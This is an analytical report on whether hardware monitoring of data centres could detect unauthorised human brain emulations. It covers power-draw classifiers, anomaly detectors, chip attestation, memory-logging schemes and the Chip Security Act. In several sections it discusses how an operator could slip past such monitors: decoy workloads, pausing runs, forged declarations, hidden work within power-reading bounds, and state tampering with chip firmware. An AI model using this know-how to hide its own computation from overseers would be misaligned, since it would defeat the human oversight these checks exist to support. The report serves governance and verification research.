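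Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could classify an emulation differently. It cannot detect how much memory a job uses, and its closest examples to spike delivery are random reads and writes, which are labeled non-AI. Fourteen of its features measure the share of the signal in successive frequency bands. If the bands are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, one runs from about 5,000 to 13,000 cycles a second, which would include the rhythm of a real-time emulation. A strong signal there might be distinctive, but the classifier has no label for emulation.

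Other readings might be more useful, such as whether a chip's matrix circuits are in use. None of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings measures this directly. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software can measure it, and Rahman and Tajdari mention it as an additional source of evidence. Few training jobs would fill a chip's memory while leaving its matrix circuits mostly idle.

The amount of arithmetic per byte of memory read could also help monitors distinguish workloads. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training AI configurations fell within the range typical of training, so this measure alone could not separate training from other AI work. An emulation with simple neurons would do much less arithmetic per byte than training, which might make it easier to distinguish from training. Language models that are writing answers also do little arithmetic per byte, so they would remain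 a likely source of confusion.

### A test with existing simulators

Researchers could test whether monitors recognise this kind of computation before a human emulation exists, because spiking simulators already run on ordinary GPUs. They could start with the standard model of a square millimetre of cortex. Senk and colleagues report that the simulators GeNN and NEST GPU have each run it on a single GPU. They also describe matching the simulation's timestamps to a power record, so the experimenter can discard the period when the program is still building the network.

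The standard model would need some changes to resemble an emulation. Its 300 million synapses would take about 4.8 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, or 3% of an H200's 141 gigabytes. The network would have to be 20 to 30 times larger to fill that memory. The lower figure is based on the density that Golosio and colleagues reached with NEST GPU.

The simulator would also have to store every synapse, as an emulation of a particular person would. Senk and colleagues note that the model's correlation measures stay the same if one average replaces the individual synapse strengths within each population. A test that used these averages, or regenerated connections as CerebroSim does instead of storing them, would record memory traffic that differs from such an emulation's.

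A network that filled the chip's memory might run slower than real time. GeNN took 0.27 seconds to simulate one second of the standard model on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer card. At that speed per synapse, a network 20 to 30 times larger would take 5 to 8 seconds for each simulated second, and its cycle would repeat 1,200 to 1,800 times a second instead of the 10,000 expected at real time. An H200 reads memory faster and should do better, but the test should still include a small network running at real time and a large one that fills the memory.

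A modest version could combine the two simulators, two network sizes, two firing rates, and learning switched on or off, for 16 simulations. Ten one-minute runs of each would take less than three hours of GPU time. The experimenter should use a current probe on an H200, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, and log the nine built-in readings at the same time, so that both published methods could be tried on the same runs. A further set with five-compartment neurons would bring the test closer to a detailed emulation.

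Much of the comparison material already exists. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for their workloads. The main additions should be complete programs that a classifier is likely to confuse with a spiking simulation, such as graph analysis, models of many interacting agents, and a language model generating answers.

The analysis could begin by running the published classifiers unchanged on a spiking simulation to see how they label it. The experimenter would then add spiking simulation as a new label and refit the classifiers, leaving one simulator out of the training examples. If a classifier fitted to GeNN also recognised NEST GPU, it would have detected something common to the computation. If it failed, it would probably have learned features specific to GeNN, and might miss an illegal operator using software that nobody else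 had seen. The experimenter could also fit a classifier like the one for Summit with no spiking examples, to see whether it labelled the simulations "unknown".

Good results on one GPU would show that a monitor could recognise this kind of simulation, but not that it could tell whether the simulation was of a particular person. Tests on one GPU would also leave out the traffic between GPUs. At Golosio and colleagues' density, eight GPUs could hold about 20 billion synapses, roughly one eight-thousandth of the number in a human brain, and their software already supports two ways of exchanging spikes between GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari found training easier to detect when it ran on several GPUs, because the traffic between them provided extra evidence. Spike traffic would be steadier than training traffic, and recordings from an eight-GPU machine could show whether it also makes simulations easier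 to detect.

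## Could a monitor tell an emulated person from a research simulation?

A classifier that reliably recognised large spiking simulations could pick a few brain-like jobs out of thousands of others. Some or all of the selected jobs might be neuroscientists' models, perhaps running on the same software an emulation would use.

### One program, many brains

NEST GPU, the simulator that Golosio and colleagues extended, can run very different networks. They used it to run the macaque cortex model and, in their largest runs, a random network in which any neuron could connect to any other. The user switches between networks by giving the program a different description. Someone with a finished scan of a human brain could, in principle, load it in much the same way.

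The two networks did use the hardware differently. The macaque areas vary in size and activity, so each GPU sent spikes only to the GPUs that needed them. In the random network the load was even, and exchanging spikes among all the GPUs in a group together was more efficient. A monitor that recorded traffic between GPUs might therefore distinguish brain-like wiring from random wiring.

Telling one emulated human brain from another would be much harder. A program takes the same steps to deliver a spike through a strong synapse as through a weak one, so synapse strengths affect the hardware's activity only by changing which neurons fire. Two people's brains would produce somewhat different activity, but so would one person's brain when awake and when asleep.

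Privacy-preserving monitors don't record the data being processed, which a regulator would need to tell an emulated person from a research simulation. The omission matters little for AI, since Rahman and Tajdari could tell without that data whether a GPU was training a model. But a brain simulation's stored connections could have come from a random-number generator, an average of many brains or one person's scan, and the chip's temperature, memory use and power draw could be nearly the same in all three cases.

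Research on detecting AI training has found a similar limitation. Kimpson and colleagues describe a decoy that goes through the steps of training, including the optimizer update, and then discards the result. They conclude that a detection shows that a workload is following a training-like schedule, but not that anyone is training a model.

### The lawful jobs most likely to cause confusion

In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, built with Japan's University of Electro-Communications and other partners. The model has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. GeekWire (2025) reported that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that the full-scale run took at most 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it at the Allen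 Institute, said that even much smaller models with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The mouse cortex simulation used all of Fugaku, which has more than 158,000 nodes, although a human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as the model. Most of the computing power went into simulating each neuron in detail. A regulator who saw a whole supercomputer running a spiking simulation could not tell from the simulation's size whether it was modeling a mouse cortex in detail or a human brain much more crudely. Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would also fit on Fugaku.

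Human-scale research models exist too, including the Fudan run, whose wiring came from one researcher's MRI scan. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, describes a simulation of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses that covered the cerebral cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. The simulation reproduced the beta and gamma waves of a resting brain. Even if a monitor could detect brain rhythms in a machine's power draw, it would also find them in a lawful research model like this one.

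The mouse simulation still differs from an emulation. It is a composite rather than a copy of one mouse, because its data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, which pool measurements from many animals. It also lacks plasticity (the ability of connections to change), neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. But Arkhipov says better models would need all three, and that the long-term goal is to build models of whole brains, eventually human ones. Lawful simulations will probably look more like emulations as neuroscience improves.

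### Jobs missing from the examples

Until researchers add spiking simulations to the datasets, a brain emulation would present existing classifiers with the open-set problem. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco 2023), a survey of open-set recognition, describes the field's aim as detecting classes absent from the training examples while still sorting the known classes well. An ordinary classifier must choose among known labels, and its choices can be erratic even on familiar kinds of work.

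Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two forest classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every recording of a language model reading its prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed a run in which training was hidden beside inference. Both had learned from examples of models reading prompts. If a different model and a slightly different recording method can change the labels this much, neither classifier's label for an emulation would deserve much trust.

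Anomaly detection avoids the forced choice by learning only what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. Kimpson fitted such a detector to recordings of a GPU while it was idle, processed prompts and generated answers. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which training was running, although it had been given no examples of training. Its alarm was also on 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran non-AI jobs, so it would probably flag a spiking simulation as well.

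An alarm from this detector means only that the work differs from what the operator declared. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all received scores in the same narrow range, so the score does not indicate which one is running. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not show that anyone broke the rules.

This approach suits a machine with a short list of permitted jobs. On a public supercomputer it would trigger an investigation of every new program. Karimi and colleagues planned to regroup Summit's unknown jobs every three or four months and have a staff member decide whether any new group deserved its own label. They left out groups of fewer than 50 jobs. An emulation that ran for months might count as a single job, so it would stay among the unknowns indefinitely. They also averaged each job's power over its nodes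 to compare small jobs with large ones. A monitor looking for emulations should keep the number of nodes, since size is one of the few things that could narrow the list of candidates.

### How many innocent jobs would be flagged?

Unauthorised emulations would presumably be rare, so most alarms would be false even if the classifier were good. If one of 10,000 large jobs were an unauthorised emulation, a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of the other jobs would raise about 300 false alarms. The 3% is based on Rahman and Tajdari, who measured a false-positive rate of 3.06% when detecting training. Nobody has measured the rate for spiking simulations.

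9,999 innocent jobs × 0.03 = about 300 false alarms

If the classifier also catches 99% of emulations, a flagged job has about a 0.3% chance of being the emulation. No court or regulator could reasonably shut down a customer on that basis.

An inspector could ask the customers behind the flagged jobs for records, such as a contract, a grant or a project description. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that this clears 95% of the innocent jobs, while one emulation operator in ten gets through with forged papers. The inspector then interviews the staff behind the remaining jobs, and the same rates apply.

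| Stage | Innocent jobs still flagged | Chance that the emulation is still flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 300 | 99% | 0.3% |
| After a records request | 15 | 89% | 6% |
| After an interview as well | 0.75 on average | 80% | 52% |

The records request helps most in practice, because it reduces the number of investigations from 300 to about 15. But the table's figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently. A second classifier using the same power readings would probably be wrong about many of the same jobs. An interview would add little if the staff repeated the claims in the forged papers.

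Lawful brain simulations would be harder to clear than the table suggests. If 20 of the 10,000 jobs were research simulations, a good detector of spiking networks would correctly flag nearly all of them. A weather service could show what it was doing with a few documents, but a neuroscience group would have to show that its model did not copy a particular person, which a grant letter might not prove.

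The 3% rate also applies to windows of about 30 seconds, not to whole jobs. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so if errors fell at random, a permitted job would trigger about 86 false alarms a day. Kimpson's monitor used five-second windows and raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate 20,000 GPUs monitored separately would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor would have to combine the readings from all of a job's chips before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

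Restricting the search to large jobs matters just as much. Summit's scheduler recorded 1.6 million jobs in 2021, so a 3% false-positive rate across all of them would produce 48,000 false alarms a year, or more than 130 a day. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce false alarms, but Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to accept more of them in order to miss less, and a cloud provider to accept missing more in order to have fewer. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.3% would leave only 30 innocent jobs flagged in the example, but nobody can say how many emulations the monitor would then miss.

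### What could separate the cases, and what it would cost in privacy

The length of a run is the easiest clue to get, since a provider's billing records already show it. At 32 seconds per simulated second, simulating an hour of mouse brain activity would occupy all of Fugaku for 32 hours, and researchers in other fields, such as astronomy and drug discovery, need the machine too. A captive emulated person might run for months. The clue will weaken as simulators get faster, because researchers hope to study some diseases that develop slowly, such as Alzheimer's, and may want long runs too. An operator could also hide a long run by pausing it.

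A provider could also count the bytes a workload loads at the start without reading them, which would reveal little about the customer. An emulation of a particular person would have to load its connections from storage, and moving 4.5 petabytes over one 400-gigabit link would take about 25 hours. Researchers can generate many other models from rules. Golosio and colleagues built the macaque network directly in GPU memory in under a minute. A large initial load would therefore help to rule out random networks and models like CerebroSim that regenerate their wiring, but not a research model built from a detailed scan. AI developers with large collections of video may also move petabytes.

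An emulated person's link to a body with senses could also help tell the two apart, since the mouse model mostly lacks one. Measuring how much data passes between the brain program and the body program would intrude little. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe putting models into simulated or robotic bodies to test them against the original animal's behaviour, so a link would not prove that the job was emulating a person. Reading the data would reveal more, but it would expose everything the person saw, heard and said during the monitoring.

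An inspector could instead ask to talk to the simulation. A model of a resting cortex would not answer, so a reply would justify a closer look. However, the operator could pause the program, substitute another or alter the emulated person beforehand. The conversation would also intrude on someone who may not have agreed to being emulated or questioned.

The scan's origin would be stronger evidence. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses currently means preserving it after death and cutting it into thin slices, so a lawful human scan should be traceable to a donor, a consent form and a laboratory. Zanichelli and colleagues note that data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual are exceptionally rare. A customer who held both kinds of data for one person might well be trying to copy that person.

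Checking the origin would expose the donor's medical history and perhaps the family's, and it would not prove that the documents described the file that was running. An inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the data with one taken from the approved scan, but an emulation that learns constantly changes its synapse strengths, so its running state would soon stop matching. The inspector could instead compare the wiring itself, but that would mean reading a more intimate record of the donor than any medical history.

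Checking the customer's other records would clear many research jobs with less intrusion. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) lists the Japanese and American grants behind the mouse simulation, the four project numbers under which the team received time on Fugaku, and the organisation that gave technical support for the full-scale run. An inspector could confirm all of this with the funders without examining the computer. Searching the records for keywords would work less well, because one of the grants supports work towards "building a human digital brain", and a search could mistake the mouse simulation for a human emulation.

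Private companies rarely publish such details, and requesting them could expose trade secrets or unpublished research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that hardware monitoring could be used for unreasonable surveillance of people using chips for legitimate purposes. The risk would be greater here than with AI training, because the regulator would be asking many innocent customers what their programs were for.

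### Two identical copies, one of them illegal

Suppose a hospital runs an emulation of a patient who agreed to it, and an employee steals the file and runs it on the same kind of cluster elsewhere. Both clusters would run the same program on the same stored brain. If the two copies received the same inputs, their memory traffic and power draw would match except for small variations in the hardware. If the inputs differed, the signals would diverge because the copies were doing different things, but that difference would not show which copy was lawful.

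Full access to the code and data would not help either, because the files would be identical. One copy is lawful because of the patient's consent and the hospital's permission, neither of which is part of the computation. If the patient withdrew consent, the hospital's emulation would become unauthorised without any change in how it ran.

A law on emulations would therefore need a licence or a register. Each entry could list the operator, the approved site, the number of copies allowed and the date permission ends. If a monitor found an emulation at an unregistered site, the regulator would have grounds to act without knowing whose brain it was. A thief might claim the hospital's licence number, but the regulator would then see two sites using one entry and could ask the hospital which was genuine.

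Extra copies at a licensed site would be harder to find. An operator with 60,000 H100s would have memory for only one emulation that kept all its synapses. If it had 200,000, the regulator would have to know what the rest were running.

A register would create its own privacy risk, since it would list the people who exist as software and where they run. Thieves and blackmailers would want that list. The regulator could replace names with codes and leave the key with another agency, but a thief could still find the emulations from the addresses alone.

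## Could checks built into chips, or checks on declared work, close the gap?

A classifier has to recognise an emulation among everything else a chip might be doing. An inspector could instead require operators to declare every large job, then check that the declared work ran and that nothing else did. Any undeclared job would break the rules, so the inspector would not need to know what an emulation looks like. Researchers developed this approach for agreements on AI training, and governments have barely begun to use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on computing totals reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

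### Logs, transcripts and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a complete scheme for monitoring AI training. A chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the AI model held in its fast memory. The firmware would compute a hash of that copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, and store the hash where the operator could not alter it. The operator would keep the copy and a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

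An inspector would then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a transcript that accounts for it. The two sides would test, without repeating the whole run, whether the transcript could have produced the copied data. Governments would also track chips from the factory on, so that nobody could build up an unlisted stock.

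Random sampling works well against large jobs, and an emulation would be one. Suppose it occupied 56,000 of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents for a month, and that each chip saved a fingerprint about once every ten days, as in Shavit's example. A randomly chosen chip would have a 0.14% chance of belonging to the emulation, and a chip that did belong to it would have a 95% chance of holding at least one fingerprint from that month. The number of chips, n, that inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of finding one follows from:

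1 − (1 − 0.0014 × 0.95)^n = 0.9, so n = about 1,730 chips a month

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 21 inspectors could be enough worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The figure of 21 is inferred from Shavit's method and assumes that every chip is registered and keeps accurate logs.

The scheme's logging would not cover emulations. Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell AI training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. A brain simulation would count as other work. A law on emulations would have to extend logging to all large jobs, which Shavit mentioned as a possibility, and inspectors would have to work out afterwards what kind of job each copy of memory came from.

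### What shipped chips can prove

Some of the groundwork for chip-based checks already exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines attestation as the process by which a chip proves its identity with a unique embedded cryptographic key. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 does this with keys fused in at the factory, accepts only signed firmware when it starts, and can send a report on its state for another processor to verify.

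The reports cover little of what an inspector would want to know. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, Nvidia's service for its two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell, confirms the firmware's state and whether a protected computing mode is on, but not the chip's location. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Accurate readings could be useful, since an emulation would combine heavy memory traffic with little arithmetic. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for catching a dishonest operator.

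In a location check, a trusted server would send the chip a question that only that chip can answer and time the reply. If the signal travels through optical fibre at two thirds of the speed of light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply proves much less, because the operator can add delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A location check could help confirm that a licensed copy of an emulation was still at its approved site, but it would not show what the chip was running.

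Offline licensing would make a chip depend on a licence that expires. In a 2024 RAND proposal that Ansari describes, a GPU with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop working without a new licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) preferred a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip and could enforce more complicated rules.

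If these switches stopped the chips running an emulated person, that person would lose every memory formed since the last save, whereas a company can restart an AI training run from its last saved version. Petrie's blocks would also introduce faults into the calculation as they shut down. A law would have to make the chips save the emulation's state before a licence could take effect.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Possible use against an unauthorised emulation |
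|---|---|---|
| Proof of a chip's identity and firmware | In shipped Nvidia chips | Basis for the other checks |
| Activity counters | In shipped chips, but not protected against the operator | Could show low arithmetic and heavy memory use |
| Location checks | Possible with software on some chips, not required by law | Could confirm an approved site |
| Logs of memory contents | Proposal | Could show that a chip held undeclared data |
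| Offline licences and off-switches | Proposal | Could stop unlicensed chips, at some risk to the emulated person |
| Guarantee processor | Proposal | Could check several kinds of declaration |

Sources disagree about how soon location checks could work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that current hardware has neither location checks nor offline licences, and that neither can be added later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, judged a software version of location checks feasible in the near future, using a few dozen servers that would cost less than $1 million over several years.

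The more demanding mechanisms would take much longer to build. Aarne and colleagues (2024), cited by Ansari, estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. That would be in time for an emulation in the mid-2040s, but might not be if much more capable AI made emulation possible sooner.

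### The American bill on chip security

The Chip Security Act, a response to the smuggling of AI chips into China, is the main American attempt to put such checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

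The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose from several options, including periodic visits to the buyer's site. Built-in location checks would therefore not be compulsory.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing.

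In July, sources expected the bill to be part of a major amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed them.

Even if passed, the bill would do little to detect emulations. It deals with where exported chips end up, so it would not cover a chip sold and used in the United States. The Senate version comes closer to checking what a chip computes. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it would order a one-year study of further security methods, including workload verification, and the Commerce Department could then require some of them.

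### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

An inspector who does not trust a chip's own reports can measure its power from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computation such a reading could exclude. Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity:

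β = most hidden operations consistent with the reading ÷ operations the machine could do in the same time

If β were 0.1, an operator could have done undeclared work equal to a tenth of the machine's full capacity without contradicting the power reading. In practice β is never zero, because the energy needed for one operation varies, so the same energy use can correspond to many different amounts of work. On an Nvidia A100, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format.

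In the worst case, where the inspector knew only the power reading and the number format of the declared work, β was 1.16. It can exceed one because the formula measures capacity in the declared format, and chips run faster in some other formats. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible. But in tests on a real chip, extra work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity went unnoticed.

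The bound falls as the inspector learns more. If the inspector can re-run the declared work on similar hardware and measure its energy use, β drops to 0.34. It drops to 0.059 if the inspector can also assume that any hidden work would be the transformer calculations used in language models, and that the chip was warm and in use throughout. Both figures depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet verify. Without it, re-running the work leaves β at about 1.

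The 0.059 figure does not apply directly to an emulation, which would not consist of transformer calculations. The power behind it carries over better. Multiplying β by the A100's peak speed and by the energy assumed for each hidden operation gives the power that could go unexplained on one chip:

worst case: 1.16 × 312 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.51 × 10^-12 joules = 185 watts

most informed case: 0.059 × 312 × 10^12 operations per second × 2.53 × 10^-12 joules = 47 watts

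Across 56,000 chips, that comes to about 10 megawatts in the worst case and 2.6 megawatts in the most informed one. By the earlier estimates for synapses and neurons, the chips for a real-time emulation with five-compartment neurons would need roughly 5 megawatts. A power meter alone could therefore miss the emulation, but a well-informed inspector might notice it. The comparison is rough because it applies measurements from single A100s to a large cluster of newer chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their bound to many devices. An emulation running below human speed would draw less power.

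### Comparing a chip's current with its declaration

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the November 2026 paper whose anomaly detector was introduced earlier, Kimpson also tested a way to check both what kind of work ran and how much. Using a current probe clamped to the power supply of one H200, Kimpson recorded 62 runs over several days, totaling 23.4 hours, with a small language model of 168 million parameters.

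The detector is an isolation forest trained only on recordings of declared work. Its randomly built decision trees measure how easily a new five-second recording can be separated from the training recordings, and one that takes few splits to separate gets a high score. Kimpson used further recordings of declared work to set the score above which the detector flags a recording.

On a day of recordings set aside for testing, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training that Kimpson scored, typically three seconds after the training began. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was writing answers. However, the lowest-scoring hidden work scored close to the highest-scoring declared work.

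The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. If the recordings leave out a permitted job, the monitor raises an alarm whenever that job runs, and the inspector soon discovers the mistake. If the operator runs prohibited work while the inspector is recording, the monitor can miss later hidden work without giving any warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work that should set it off. Recordings also need to cover more than one day. In one check, a detector using a single day's recordings flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

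The earlier results suggest that the monitor would probably flag an undeclared emulation but would work poorly on a licensed one. Recordings of an emulated person at rest might not match recordings of the same person during an argument, and no list of declared activities could cover everything a person might do. An inspector could record many states, but each added recording would make the monitor more likely to miss undeclared work.

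### Can an inspector re-run a brain?

Re-running declared work is the strongest check on what a machine did. It works best if the same program produces the same result each time it is given the same data. Shavit expects that even AI training would not repeat perfectly, because of hardware-level differences. Whether spiking simulations would repeat exactly has to be inferred from how the simulators work.

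Random spikes need not prevent a checker from rerunning a declared emulation exactly. The operator could hand over the starting values of the random-number generator, so that the rerun would repeat the same draws. CerebroSim rebuilds its synapses this way. The operator would also have to record anything the emulated person saw or heard from outside.

Spike timing is harder to reproduce. When thousands of spikes reach a neuron, the chip adds them in whatever order they arrive, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. A tiny difference in the total can move one spike to a neighbouring time step, and in a chaotic network the change then spreads until the two runs no longer match. Programmers could prevent this by adding the inputs in a fixed order or by using whole numbers, though either would probably slow the run.

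An inspector could avoid much of the problem by re-running a small piece of the emulation for a short time. One chip of a 56,000-chip emulation would hold about 1.5 million neurons. To repeat one second of that chip's work, the inspector would need the contents of its memory (80 gigabytes or less) and a record of the spikes that arrived during that second. By the earlier traffic estimates, that record would be between 17 megabytes and 34 gigabytes. The inspector could allow a few mismatched spikes and still notice if the operator had declared a different program.

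Re-running a whole emulation would be expensive and ethically doubtful, because it would take a second cluster as large as the first and run the person again. On Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, the check would repeat the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Re-running one chip's share would be much easier to justify, because it would process only a small fragment of the brain.

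Checking memory could be a simpler way to detect undeclared work. An emulation could not share a chip with a declared job that filled most of the fast memory. If the declared job were small, the inspector could use the random-data puzzle described earlier to check that the rest of the memory was free.

### What happens when the operator declares "neuroscience"

Suppose an operator declares a large brain simulation for medical research, but the program is an emulation built from a stolen scan. The power draw, logs and re-run would all match the declared program, because the declared computation did take place. These checks test only whether it took place, so they would not detect the false claim about where the data came from.

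Declarations could therefore include the source of the wiring. For some simulations, an inspector could check this almost completely. If a laboratory said it had drawn its connections at random from published averages, the inspector could run the same recipe to rebuild a sample of the network and compare it with the matching sample in the chips' memory. A match would show that the simulation did not copy a particular person's wiring, because no short recipe could produce that. The inspector would have to make the comparison at the start, before learning changed the synapse strengths.

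Models that combine measurements from many brains would take more work to check, though an inspector could compare some of them with public databases. That comparison could not clear a model built from one detailed human scan. The inspector would need proof that the donor consented, and getting it would intrude on the donor's privacy.

Declarations would help even where the inspector could not verify them, because the law could make it a separate offence to lie to a regulator about the source of a file. That lie could be easier to prove in court than the claim that a program was an emulation of a person, which might be hard to establish.

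### Mechanisms that assume AI's arithmetic

Several proposals would have to change to cover emulations. Shavit's logs track a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and his transcripts describe how training changed them. An emulation would have synapse strengths instead of weights, and its transcript would have to describe a simulated life rather than a list of training examples.

Limits on arithmetic would suit emulations even less. Petrie's blocks would subtract each authorised computation from an allowance, and other designs would stop a chip after a set number of operations. An emulation does so little arithmetic for its size that an allowance large enough for AI could last it for years, so a time-based licence would work better.

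Limits on connections between chips might not stop an emulation either. Aarne and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. An emulation's traffic could be well below or well above that, depending on how its neurons were arranged. A limit strict enough to stop every arrangement would block many lawful scientific programs.

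### The case for the checks, and the objections

Supporters of such checks can point out that a declaration rule would need no examples of emulations, and that a modest number of random inspections could cover many chips. Hashes would also let inspectors confirm facts about a file without reading it. The extra circuitry might be small. Petrie's design would need fewer than 400 million transistors on an H100, about half a percent of the chip's total.

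The running costs could be much higher, because a guarantee processor would have to inspect everything that entered or left a chip, which could slow the machine. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown. The delays would slow a brain simulation more than AI training, because the simulation exchanges data up to 10,000 times a second. At that rate, a delay of ten microseconds at each exchange would take up a tenth of the time available to a real-time emulation.

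Memory logs would be disruptive too. If each of 56,000 chips saved its memory once every ten days, some chip would pause about every 15 seconds, and the others would have to wait while it copied 80 gigabytes, which could take more than a second. Anyone talking to the emulated person would notice the pauses, though the emulated person might not.

The stored copies would also threaten privacy. Over ten days they would add up to about as much data as the whole brain, though the pieces would come from different moments. Under a rule against unauthorised copying, lawful operators would thus have to keep an archive that thieves would want. Outside probes carry a similar risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which physical signals from chips revealed the design of AI models, and signals from an emulation might likewise reveal something about the person.

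Location checks have caused a milder version of this dispute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building them into chips would give attackers a new way in. The Center for AI Safety replies that timing checks protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. This reply is plausible for location checks but would not apply to checks that copy or re-run a chip's computations.

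Most of these schemes would never cover chips that have already been sold. Shavit noted this problem in 2023, when there were hundreds of thousands of such chips, and the number has grown since. If human emulation does not arrive until the 2040s, most of today's chips will probably have been scrapped by then, but every year that chips are sold without built-in checks adds to the stock that inspectors cannot monitor.

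The checks would be weakest against a government that ran an emulation itself, perhaps of a prisoner or a foreign official. It could exempt its own data centres, and it might press a domestic chipmaker to sign firmware that did not keep accurate logs. With unlimited physical access to a chip, the government's engineers could probably defeat its protections. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector can see, and Ansari likewise argues for making tampering detectable rather than impossible.

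That answer requires inspectors the government does not control. Shavit suggests that states unwilling to admit foreigners to a data centre could send selected chips to a neutral site. Removing a chip from a running emulation would interrupt it, so a government could object, perhaps rightly, that the inspection endangered the person inside. Governments would also hesitate to buy chips that others could switch off from abroad. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose requiring several governments to approve a licence together, but a government that wanted to keep an emulated prisoner could refuse to join.

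## Would small, slow or geographically spread emulations go unnoticed?

The tools for finding an emulation work best when it runs on a large machine, in one place, at close to human speed. An operator could instead use a smaller machine, run the emulation more slowly, or spread it across several sites. Physics sets fairly firm limits on slow and scattered emulations, but much weaker limits on how far someone could compress an emulation or how small the necessary hardware will be by the time human emulation is possible.

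### A slow emulation still needs its memory

Slowing an emulation down spreads the same arithmetic over more time. In real time, an event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons needs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At one hundredth of that speed it needs 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which about 50 H100s could supply. It needs the same amount of memory at any speed, because it still has to store every synapse. If no synapses are dropped, that takes 4.5 petabytes, the memory of 56,000 H100s.

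Mouse brain simulations have the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top GPU of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but it held at most 288 gigabytes, so four to seven would be needed for the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a simulation of the human cerebellum on Japan's K computer, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 578 times slower than real time and still occupied 82,944 nodes.

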